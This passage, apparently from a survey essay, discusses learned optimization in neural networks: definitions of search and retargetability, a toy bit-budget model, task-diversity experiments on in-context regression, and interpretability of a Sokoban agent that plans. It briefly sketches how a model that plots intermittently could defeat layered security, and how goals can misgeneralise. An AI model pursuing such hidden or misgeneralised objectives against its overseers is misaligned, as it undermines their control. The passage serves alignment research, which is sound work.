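Other critics question whether the regression network performs a search. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that this would include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix. Sourbut calls that a powerful heuristic and reserves "search" for procedures that generate proposals and evaluate them. The objection fits the deeper regression networks fairly well, since their layers appear to approximate such an inverse. Even *Searching for Search*, which starts from the 2019 definition, concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

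### A circuit with three losses

The forum summary describes the retargetability criterion as attractive, then tests it with a hypothetical transformer circuit. Depending on the prompt, the circuit runs gradient descent on any of three losses: squared error, absolute error, or the largest single error. The summary raises the question of whether this circuit is retargetable.

The three losses call for quite different computations. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.4, one step from zero gives these predictions:

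| Loss | What determines the step | Prediction | Prediction if the label 4 were 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Every label times its input | 6 | 49.2 |
| Mean absolute error | The sign of every label times its input | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Largest error | The sign and input of the example with the largest error | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The original layer can produce only the first row. The other two losses require output that doesn't depend on the size of a label, and no choice of examples will make the layer produce that.

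By nostalgebraist's reasoning, the new circuit should still fail the criterion. A layer built for absolute error would be one more fixed formula, as nostalgebraist noted, and three fixed formulas with a switch cannot handle a fourth loss. But the circuit also meets the criterion, because it takes a different objective and pursues it. The forum author then moved the switch from the prompt to a parameter inside the network, so that only someone editing the network could change its objective. If editing is allowed, it has to be limited, since enough changes can turn any circuit into any other. The author suspected that there was no clear cutoff.

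Flint treats retargetability as a matter of degree and keeps it out of the definition of an optimizing system. It depends on whether a microscopic change can give a system a different target. Altering a few memory registers can retarget a robot that moves a vase, but generally no microscopic change can retarget a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once. Treating retargetability as a matter of degree suits the three-loss circuit better than a yes-or-no test, provided that the size of the change and the range of new objectives are assessed separately. A tiny change is enough to retarget the circuit, but only to one of two other objectives.

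Under Flint's test, a system optimizes if it keeps heading for its target when something disturbs it on the way. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the square-root program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. The regression construction fails this test. With a step size of 0.2, its first layer writes −3 into the query's label slot, on the way to a final answer of 6. If someone resets that slot to 0, the later layers supply only the part that was still missing, and the answer approaches 3 instead. The network has already subtracted the explained part from the example labels, so no later layer can detect the loss. A program that ran the same gradient descent but stored its current estimate would pass.

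### Whether retargetable search is what makes a system dangerous

Being retargetable is not enough to make an optimizer dangerous. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the formula for the derivative makes Flint's program find the square root of three, but does not make it more dangerous.

A search process inside the network could help with safety. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed that researchers with good enough tools for reading a network's internals should find its search process and its internal concept of something such as what the user intends, then make that concept the target of the search. The inner alignment problem would disappear because the developers would set the learned objective directly. The method works only if the network has a search that can be redirected, and Wentworth did not think it robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly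 wrong target could be disastrous.

It is harder to say whether a system needs retargetable search to be dangerous. Wentworth raised the possibility that a system without it might not be very dangerous. A commenter on the proposal gave the chess program Stockfish as a reason for doubt. Its search could in principle serve any goal on the board, but much of its strength comes from heuristics and endgame tables that are only about winning. Someone who wanted it to maximize its pawns at some point in the game would have to replace most of these. Stockfish is still extremely good at winning, and another system could be just as specialized in a harmful goal. Another participant replied that such specialized systems would not be generally intelligent, and that most of the catastrophic risk comes from systems that are. That is a reasonable reply about the most extreme risks, but it does not show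 that a specialized system is safe.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a further point in the same discussion by separating two designs. In one, the whole system is a search, with a single goal built into it. Shah saw no reason why training would keep that search general, since heuristics specific to the goal would make it faster. In the other design, the search is a subroutine, which the rest of the system calls with one subproblem after another. That search is retargetable, but Shah asked what its learned objective would be. The goals come from whatever calls it. This is awkward for anyone who wants retargetability to mark out the dangerous cases. A fully retargetable search has no goal of its own to fear, and a search that has served one goal throughout training may be hard to redirect. (Wentworth's answer was to change the goal only in the outermost call and leave the subproblems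 alone.)

A harmful system may not need to search most of the time. In a forum discussion, a commenter imagined a prison with five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable. A prisoner who would walk through an open door but never plans an escape gets past all five about once in 100,000 tries. A prisoner who lives the same way for 23 hours a day but plots for one will look for a plan that defeats all five layers together, so for security purposes he resembles one who plots all day. By the same reasoning, finding a harmless line-fitter inside a large model would not show much about the model's other computations. Someone replied that the risk can be stated without mentioning search, since a system's abilities may carry over to new situations while its goal, as judged from its behaviour, does not. The definition still affects the remedy, because a tool that looks for an objective written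 in the weights would miss a system whose bad behaviour comes from habits.

Retargetable search is therefore not enough to make a system dangerous, and these cases suggest that a system can be dangerous without it. Knowing whether a system has it is more useful for working out what developers could do about a bad objective once they had found one.

### What the result changes

The regression result provides an example of a trained neural network that optimizes internally. Before 2022, a sceptic could dismiss the whole worry by saying that networks would not learn to do this. Evan Hubinger had argued in his AXRP interview that they would, because search is relatively simple and generalizes well, but he had no trained network to point to. A later comment in the forum thread said that the paper answers the claim that an internal optimization algorithm is too inefficient or too unnatural for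 training to find. The paper does not answer the claim that training will favour optimizers that fit data over optimizers that pursue consequences.

The networks learned to fit data when they were trained to do so and when the structure of a single layer was already close to what the task required. This shows that networks can learn to fit data in context, but it is weaker evidence that networks trained on other tasks would. Language models may also use examples mainly to recognise the task, as Shen and colleagues suggested. Nostalgebraist argued that if in-context learning in real language models involves working out the objective from the context, a circuit with a fixed loss cannot explain it.

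The step from fitting data to acting on the world is not a large one in the arithmetic, however. Let the inputs 1 and 2 be the number of degrees by which one unit of heating warms two rooms, and let the labels 2 and 4 be the rises that someone wants. The weight that minimizes the squared error is still 2, but now it is the best setting for the heater, and a query of 1 makes the layer output it. Connected to the heater, the same layer chooses an action by the temperatures it would bring about. Nothing in the loss has changed. The numbers have acquired a meaning, somebody has supplied the effects of the action, and the output goes somewhere. The claim that danger depends on the structure of the objective therefore has to apply to the whole system, including what its inputs represent. (Predictions can also affect the world when the score is only accuracy, which is a separate problem.)

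*Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers which learned optimizers deserve attention and sets aside whether a transformer "truly" optimizes. It argues that the ability to plan far ahead raises the probability of catastrophe more than any other part of optimization. The low end of its scale is a language model with a long context that reasons step by step. The middle is a model that can also write plans to a memory and return to them, as many present-day agents do. The high end is a system that simulates large parts of the world, such as how a population would react to a political event, and picks the action whose simulated outcome scores best.

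The essay also argues that optimization will arrive gradually, because a clean search algorithm uses a network's space inefficiently. The algorithm repeats one step many times, and a network that cannot reuse a layer must store a separate copy of the step in each layer. The essay predicts, for example, that a language model will use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. If so, a model will probably begin to optimize without a clear warning sign, and small networks will be a poor guide to large ones.

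Systems called "optimizers" differ in how far ahead they plan. The regression network's score covers nothing that happens after its output, and the heater looks one step ahead. A chess program can look many moves ahead but still score only positions on a board, so planning distance alone doesn't identify the dangerous kind of optimizer. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* is concerned with plans that are both long and about the world outside the task.

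## One kind of task, many instances: when training produces a general regression method

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their regression networks on a new random rule in every instance, but most training data is more repetitive. If the same rules recur, a network can do well either by storing them or by fitting each dataset afresh. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that what the network learns depends on how varied the instances are, and later experiments on linear regression tested a similar idea.

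### A budget for optimization

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit is one halving of the space of candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training, which tunes the network in advance, or from optimization that the trained network does itself on the one instance it is given.

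Suppose an environment has N instances and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a network that can itself do x bits of optimization uses up f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and training has to share them among all N instances, whereas the network can direct all of its x bits at whichever instance it meets. If training picks the x that gives each instance the most optimization in total, then

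$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad P-f(x)\ge 0$$

Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. Taking f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 as an illustration, the total is largest at x = N/2, provided that training can afford it:

| Instances (N) | Best x | Cost of building it | Tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
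| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 1,000 instances, setting x = N/2 = 500 would require 250,000 bits, which is more than are available, so x can be at most 100. An internal optimizer increases the total by 0.25% with ten instances and makes it ten times as large with 1,000.

The gradual rise in x comes from the choice of f. If each bit of internal optimization always required 50 bits of training, the best x would be zero for any N below 50 and would then jump to 200, the most the budget allows. The argument gives no reason to prefer one shape of f over the other.

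The model also assumes that a bit of tuning is worth as much as a bit of optimization at run time, that tuning for one instance doesn't help with any other, and that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model and admit that their definition of N is "somewhat vague", because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. One environment might have the same broad features throughout but vary in all the details, while another might contain two families of similar instances, and it isn't clear which has the larger N. They suggest holding the variation constant at every level but one. This allows environments to be ranked by how varied they are, but it doesn't give a value of N to use in the formula.

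When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a commenter objected to the assumption about f, arguing that a practical optimizer has to include knowledge of its domain, or it would repeat work that training had already done. Many problems that are hard in general are easy when they have a particular structure, and a solver that exploits the structure of one environment may be useless in another. The reply conceded that f is at best "relatively independent" of the environment.

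Another objection in the thread was that a network may never need to search, because a large enough collection of heuristics might play chess as well as anyone could want. A co-author agreed that the network inside the chess program AlphaZero probably still plays at about the level of an International Master without its programmed tree search. Someone then proposed a game that heuristics could not handle. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, the scrambling function SHA-256 replaces the string with its output after every turn, and the first bit of the result after ten turns decides the winner. The objector accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not say which tasks those are. Linear regression is useful here because both alternatives have exact formulas.

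### When one maze is enough

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training might produce a general method from a single instance. Suppose training contains one maze, and the way through it passes 10,000 forks with two branches each. Listing the right turn at every fork takes about 10,000 bits. A program that explores any maze and backs out of dead ends has a fixed length, however long the maze is. If training favours short programs, it may therefore find the general maze-solver.

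The budget model gives a different answer for this case. With N = 1 and f(x) = x², the best x is half a bit, because all the training effort can go into the one maze. The budget model limits training effort, while the maze example limits the room to store the result. That room may be limited because the network is small or because the training program penalizes large weights.

This argument also has limits. Reading off a list of turns is faster than searching, so limited running time favours the list. A transformer, for example, has to finish each forward pass in a fixed number of layers. And if the right outputs follow no pattern, as when a classifier has to learn random labels, no short program can produce them.

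### Stored rules or ridge regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers a choice of this sort. They drew a fixed list of rules, each made of eight random weights. For every training sequence, they picked one rule from the list and used it to label 16 inputs, adding some noise to the labels. The same rules recurred throughout training, but always with new inputs. Over 128 million sequences, an eight-layer transformer learned to predict each label from the examples before it. The researchers called each rule a "task" and the number of rules in the list the "task diversity".

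They compared the transformer with two predictors. A memorizing predictor knows the rules on the list and assumes that one of them produced the data. It weights each stored rule by how well the rule fits the examples, then averages:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_i p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

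$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Ridge regression is the best possible predictor if the rule could be any draw from the normal distribution that the list of rules came from. It does not use the list itself.

A case with one input shows the difference. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 2.5, and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) come from the unlisted slope 2. For the query 3, the memorizing predictor puts nearly all its weight on 2.5 and answers 7.5. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and answers 5.7, much closer to the correct 6. If the examples are (1, 2.5) and (2, 5) instead, the memorizing predictor gives the correct answer, 7.5, and ridge regression gives 7.1.

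Training uses only rules from the list, so no network can reach a lower training loss than the memorizing predictor. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression has therefore not reached the optimum for its base objective.

With up to about 64 rules, the transformer performed like the memorizing predictor, well on the list and badly on new rules. With longer lists, it did better on new rules than the memorizing predictor could and approached the performance of ridge regression. To find where its behaviour changed, the researchers kept the list fixed and increased the number of training sequences. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules, more training brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor, as expected, but with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more it brought the network closer to ridge regression. Even in the shortest of these runs, each of the 32,768 rules came up about 3,900 times, so the network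 had ample opportunity to learn them.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the networks above the threshold were merely undertrained. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules, and training it four times as long did not change that. Below the threshold, the network's predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then drifted towards those of the memorizing predictor. Above it, they kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

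Two further results fit the compression argument. Penalizing large weights more heavily lowered the threshold, though it also made the predictions worse. Giving the small transformer more layers or longer activation vectors raised its threshold. A network with more room can store a longer list before a general method becomes the better option.

The threshold also rose with the number of inputs, from roughly 2¹⁴ rules for 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. This is slower than the growth in the number of rules needed to cover the space of possible rules densely, which is exponential in the number of inputs. The transformer was therefore not relying on having seen a similar rule for every new one. It also beat a version of the memorizing predictor that blurred each stored rule by the best possible amount.

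The experiment compared predictions and did not examine the mechanism inside the network. The predictor fits data on both sides of the threshold, but its set of candidates changes from a list of stored rules to every linear rule. The threshold therefore doesn't separate networks that optimize from networks that don't. The memorizing predictor scores every stored rule by its squared error on the examples, which is at least as close to a search over candidates as the ridge regression formula is.

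### What sets the threshold

For linear attention, it is possible to calculate when the general method appears. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, did so for a single layer, using methods that are partly non-rigorous but that match simulations. They measured how much larger the error is on new rules than on training rules. With k training rules, d inputs and κ = k/d, and with long contexts, plentiful training data and no noise, the gap is

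$$g=\begin{cases}1-\kappa & \kappa<1\\ 0 & \kappa>1\end{cases}$$

The layer learns to ignore any direction in which no training rule has a component. If there are half as many rules as inputs, on average half of a new rule lies in such directions, and the layer misses that half. Once there are as many rules as inputs, no such directions remain. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found the same transition when the training rules were more concentrated in some directions than others, regardless of which rules were used in the test.

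For eight inputs, this theory predicts the change at about eight rules rather than 16,384. The numbers differ because a layer of linear attention cannot compute the memorizing predictor, whereas a full transformer can learn either that predictor or the general method. The theory therefore locates the point at which the training rules contain enough information for a general method.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the competition as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, but it becomes more complex with every extra rule, while the general predictor does not. They modelled a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on this trade-off and on the amount of training. With three fitted parameters, their model predicted the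 transformer's outputs almost perfectly in experiments on linear regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. Their explanation is close to the 2019 compression argument, except that both predictors fit data.

The most detailed study of the networks' internal workings is *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence is generated from a table of these probabilities, and the researchers varied the number of tables, K. A network can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any table, or by recognising which stored table generated the sequence and using its probabilities.

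The networks used different circuits for the two methods. For counting, they used an induction head, like those Olsson and colleagues found. For recognition, they averaged information about all neighbouring pairs into one list of numbers, from which a later layer retrieved the table. When the researchers inserted the list from one sequence while the network was processing another, the network predicted using the first sequence's table.

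Gibson and colleagues found one threshold at about 94 tables and evidence for another at about 7,000. Below 94, the network starts to memorize before the induction head has formed, and the head never develops. Between 94 and 7,000, the network generalizes first and memorizes later, because memorizing eventually gives a lower loss. Above 7,000, it appears unable to store and retrieve so many tables reliably, so it keeps the general method. The researchers estimated the upper threshold by extrapolation, because the delay before memorization grows without limit as the number of tables approaches it.

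The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each method. Slowing the growth of the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which table had produced each sequence, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold. Near 94 tables, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different methods. The budget model cannot account for such effects because it assumes that training finds the best division of labour.

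Recent work is more favorable to the 2019 model on the disputed term f(x), however. In the experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the induction head took the same time to form however many tables there were, as long as the number of tables was above the lower threshold. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives a similar result for documents whose words are drawn at random from one of D topics. The general method is to count how often each word has appeared so far and add one to every count. The amount of data needed to learn this method depends on the vocabulary size, K, but not on D. Learning the topics takes more than about D × K words of training text, or about 16,000 words for 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary. These predictions have no fitted parameters, and they matched the behavior of one-layer transformers. In both settings, the amount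 of training needed to learn a general method did not depend on how many rules there were to store, as the budget model assumes.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the number of rules determines which method a model learns. They analysed the regression problem for kernel machines, simple learners that combine fixed features of the input. As the data increases, these learners first pick up the average training rule, then the gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues had found, and finally the finer statistics that identify individual rules. On this account, the general method is an intermediate stage in learning the memorizing one.

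A network with fixed features and three inputs, trained on only four rules spaced evenly like the corners of a tetrahedron, predicted new rules almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion samples. Transformers with 12 layers kept the general method throughout training on 256 rules adjusted so that one statistic, the kurtosis, matched that of a perfect normal distribution. When trained on 256 ordinary random rules, they eventually memorized them. Long random lists of rules have statistics close to those of the normal distribution, which would explain why length seemed to be the cause.

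Researchers have not settled whether the general method lasts. According to Turnbull and Simon, kernel machines always memorize eventually, whereas Gibson and colleagues expect that a transformer with too many tables to store never will. Both can be right, because a transformer of fixed size runs out of storage capacity and a kernel machine does not. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds, as Raventós and colleagues did, that the error on new rules rises during training when there are few training rules and falls steadily when there are many.

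### Many tasks, or many instances of one

Every transformer in the experiment of Raventós and colleagues had the same narrow task of predicting a number from the examples in its input. Training on more rules was enough to change the method they used. A service can therefore perform one kind of task and still meet enough varied instances to favour an internal optimizer. This weakens the suggestion that restricting AI systems to narrow tasks, as in a system of AI services, makes learned optimizers less likely. Tic-tac-toe is a single kind of task with few possible positions, so a program can play it with simple rules. A translation service also performs one kind of task, but almost every text it receives is new. To avoid producing an optimizer, its developers would have to limit the variety of the texts, which would make the service much less useful.

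The variety of tasks is hard to count because the count depends on how the tasks are described. Suppose a company has 32,768 customers, and each customer's data follow their own linear rule. The company could describe its work as 32,768 tasks, one per customer, or as a single task, linear regression, with a new instance for every dataset. The training files would be identical either way, so the description can't affect what the network learns.

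N in the budget model depends on what counts as a policy. If a policy is a particular set of weights, every customer needs a different one, and N is 32,768. If a policy is a procedure that turns examples into a prediction, ridge regression serves every customer, and N is 1. The model's premise that each instance needs a completely distinct policy is therefore true only on the first reading. This problem is more serious than the model's acknowledged vagueness, because the general method it is meant to explain is what makes the instances look alike. In the experiments, researchers avoid the problem by counting the rules they put in. There is no such list for text, and Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of language into tasks.

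Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that some researchers use "task diversity" to mean the number of rules of one type, while others mean the number of types of rule, such as linear and quadratic. Variety in type has its own effects. When they trained a transformer on three types of regression together, its loss fell sooner than when they trained it on any one type alone.

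Kwon and colleagues also proved that a layer of linear attention can handle any new rule that is a combination of its training rules, even in regions where no training rule fell, but that it fails outside that span. If none of the training rules used the eighth input, for example, the layer would learn to fit rules for the other seven and miss any effect of the eighth, although people would call both tasks linear regression. The name of a service is therefore a poor guide both to what its network can do and to how varied its instances are.

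### Pressure towards a method, not towards a goal

In all these experiments, the training loss compares the network's prediction with an answer that the researchers' program generates. The prediction does not affect that answer, the next input, the next label or the choice of the next rule. A network that worked out the consequences of its predictions and chose among them on that basis would not reduce its loss by doing so, and would use capacity that could have gone to fitting the data. Training therefore pushes the network towards a better way of fitting lines without rewarding it for learning an objective about the world.

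None of the experiments included an environment that could respond to the network's outputs, so none could have produced a planner, and their results aren't evidence that training pushes against goals in the world. The budget model counts the bits that a network contributes at run time in the same way whether they help choose a slope or a move. In a maze or a game of chess, the outputs are moves and the reward depends on where they lead. If the positions are too varied to store, the same pressure that favours a general regression method would favour a network that searches over its own future moves.

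## A Sokoban network that plans over future game states

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small warehouse, drawn as a grid, and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make the level impossible to solve. Each move determines which position comes next, and there are far too many positions to store. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a small network that had learned to play the game and found that it plans its moves. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026).

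### The game and the network

Each training level is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. A solution of 30 steps, the median length in the training levels, earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points.

The network follows a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The network updates the numbers for each square by combining them with those for neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and its memory carries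 over to the next move.

Chess programs such as AlphaZero also contain neural networks, but programmers wrote the procedure that searches through possible moves. Nobody wrote a search procedure for the Sokoban network or gave it the rules of the game. Over two billion steps of play, the training program adjusted the network's weights towards whatever earned more reward.

The network's behaviour suggested planning before anyone had examined its internals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that the solve rate rises by 4.7% if the network can process the opening position for six extra steps before it has to move. The agent also gains thinking time by often walking in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. According to *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post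 that presented the network as a mesa-optimizer for others to study, extra thinking time removed 75% of the circles that occurred within the first five steps. When the researchers retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its pacing steps with standing still.

A commenter on the post asked whether the network might use the extra time to extract more complex features of the current position instead of looking ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read information out of a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. These predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate during extra thinking time. The researchers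 could also change the routes by editing the final layer's activations. Their edits made the agent walk the longer of two ways in 98.8% of trials and push a box the longer way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size.

### How the network builds a plan

The probes showed that the network holds a plan, and in the 2025 study Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how it makes one. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store future moves, and named them path channels. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go down. The network stores a path as a chain of neighbouring squares, each marked with the direction that leads to the next, rather than as a list of moves.

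As soon as the network receives an image of the board, it marks the first few squares of a path away from each box and the last few squares of a path into each target. Small sets of weights, called kernels, then extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a path usually runs straight until it meets a wall, a box or a target. In effect, the kernels encode the game's rules of movement, such as the rule that a box pushed right moves to the next square on the right.

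The same kernels also remove paths that lead nowhere. In one test level, a path growing backwards from a target reached a junction where it could continue upwards or turn left. Straight extension is stronger, so the path continued upwards until it hit a wall. The network produces strongly negative numbers at such a wall, and the kernels carried these back along the path to the junction. This weakened the upward branch until the left one could replace it and join the path from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. In similar cases from 512 levels, removing the negative numbers let the neighbouring part of the path survive 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49% in those for imminent moves, where negative numbers have other uses too.

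Sometimes two routes are equally good, such as down then right and right then down. The network chooses between them by inhibition. On the square where the box stands, the channel for each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. Leaving out the network's other inputs, we can write one update of the "down" value d and the "right" value r as

$$d\leftarrow a\,d-b\,r,\qquad r\leftarrow a\,r-b\,d$$

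Each update multiplies the relative lead, (d − r)/(d + r), by (a + b)/(a − b). After training, the average weights were roughly a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so each update would more than double the lead. Starting from 1.0 against 0.9, the weaker value would fall below zero after four updates. The real network includes other terms, but one route still quickly eliminated the other. When the researchers set the inhibiting weights to zero, both routes stayed active.

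Inhibition would cause trouble if two boxes had to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network avoids this by storing moves that are more than about ten steps ahead in separate channels, which the inhibition doesn't affect. Once the first box has crossed, the network transfers the second box's direction to the channels for imminent moves.

### Tests of the explanation

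To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory that a group of channels carries from one move to the next. The channels could still respond to a single image of the board, but they lost anything the network had worked out earlier. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

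The researchers also overwrote planned moves to see whether the agent would act on the new ones. It did so in 86.3% of cases when they edited the channels for box movements and in 53.2% when they edited the channels for the agent's own movements. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. When the researchers edited both sets, the agent made the new moves in 88.1% of cases. Editing the channels that hold only the next move worked about 99% of the time, but this result is less informative because those channels come just before the output.

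The network had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, and it failed on much larger ones because the numbers in the path channels faded before a long path was complete. If that explanation was right, stronger kernels should help, and multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 did let the network solve a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end. (The paper's main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) This result is good evidence for the explanation, although the narrow range of factors that worked suggests that the mechanism is delicate.

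Four other networks, trained from different random weights, developed the same main structures. The explanation is still incomplete because the researchers could not label 21 of the channels or say how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent one square also sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Is it an agentic learned optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They contrast their Sokoban network with in-context linear regression, which they call "hardly agentic". The two networks do differ in what they evaluate and what their outputs can affect. The regression network only fits data. The Sokoban network is a world-directed optimizer, with the board as its world, because it compares routes for boxes, favours those that would bring a box to a target, and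 outputs moves that push the boxes there.

It is less certain whether the network performs a search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the thinking time the network needed for a level did not correspond to the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

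By 2025 the researchers had found that the strength of the activations along a path functions as a value. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, refer to "sort of a value function". The network never gives a finished plan a single score. It plans for each box separately, without representing the whole board as it would look afterwards, and a path's strength emerges as the activations settle. Alternative paths do compete, and the network drops some of them because of where they would lead, so "search" seems a fair description if the word covers partial plans. A single regression layer matches gradient descent much more exactly than this network matches search, but the Sokoban network is the better example of what Hubinger and colleagues feared because its search is about future states of the game.

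The Sokoban network also recovers from interference, which the regression construction cannot do. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it into a worse plan and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires this kind of recovery.

Its range of goals is narrow, however. Moving the target squares redirects it at once, but it can only pursue goals that consist of pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban research grew out of work on an even simpler network, described in the post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. That network colours in the route between two points in a maze by ruling out dead ends. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but describes its range of goals as too limited for studying more capable learned optimizers. The Sokoban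 network can pursue only slightly more goals, but it is more agentic because it acts on its plans and must deal with the results.

### A value signal without the cost of a step

Training penalizes the agent for every step, so a short route earns more reward than a long one. The values in the path channels do not include this penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level that had two routes to a target, 13 and 7 squares long. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activation. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it chose the short one. The network therefore chooses the route that connects first or, if two connect at the same time, the one with stronger activation.

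In ordinary play, this rule does little harm because paths grow one square per update, so the shortest route usually connects first. The rule conflicted with the reward here because the researchers had planted routes that were nearly complete. Even then, a six-step detour would lose the network 0.6 points, compared with the 14 it earns for placing all the boxes and finishing the level.

This substitution resembles the one in the maze with red doors. It would matter more in levels where the first route to connect was much worse than another. If crossing certain squares lost the player five points, for example, a network with this rule would still take the first route to connect, even when another route lost fewer points. Training on such levels would probably have produced a different rule, but training on ordinary levels would not push the network to change this one.

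It's debatable whether the network's objective omits the step cost. The network as a whole prefers short routes, but this preference comes from how paths grow, not from a score. A second output, the critic, estimates future reward and is used only in training. The researchers think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would make it sensitive to path length. The preference for short routes is clear in the network's behaviour, but it would be missed if the network's goal were read from the path values alone.

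### The board as a world

The network plans far ahead, but only within the game. In the 2024 experiments, a probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The network receives only an image of the board, and its model of consequences covers boxes, walls and the agent's position. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the people training it, so it cannot make plans that involve them.

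This limit comes from what the network models, and the same kind of planning could work on a model of something else. If someone drew a real warehouse as a Sokoban grid and sent the network's moves to a robot, the robot would push real crates. Unlike the regression layer connected to a heater, the network has learned the effects of its actions for itself, but its model would not include whether a crate was fragile. A person in the aisle would appear as a wall, a box or empty floor, depending on how someone had drawn the grid. The network could cause harm because of what the grid left out, even without any goals beyond the grid.

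The experiments show only that training favoured pacing, in which the agent gives up points to gain time to compute. They don't show that the network represents its own need for time or includes pacing in its plans. So although time to compute isn't something on the board, the experiments don't establish that pacing is an exception, or a small case of instrumental convergence.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

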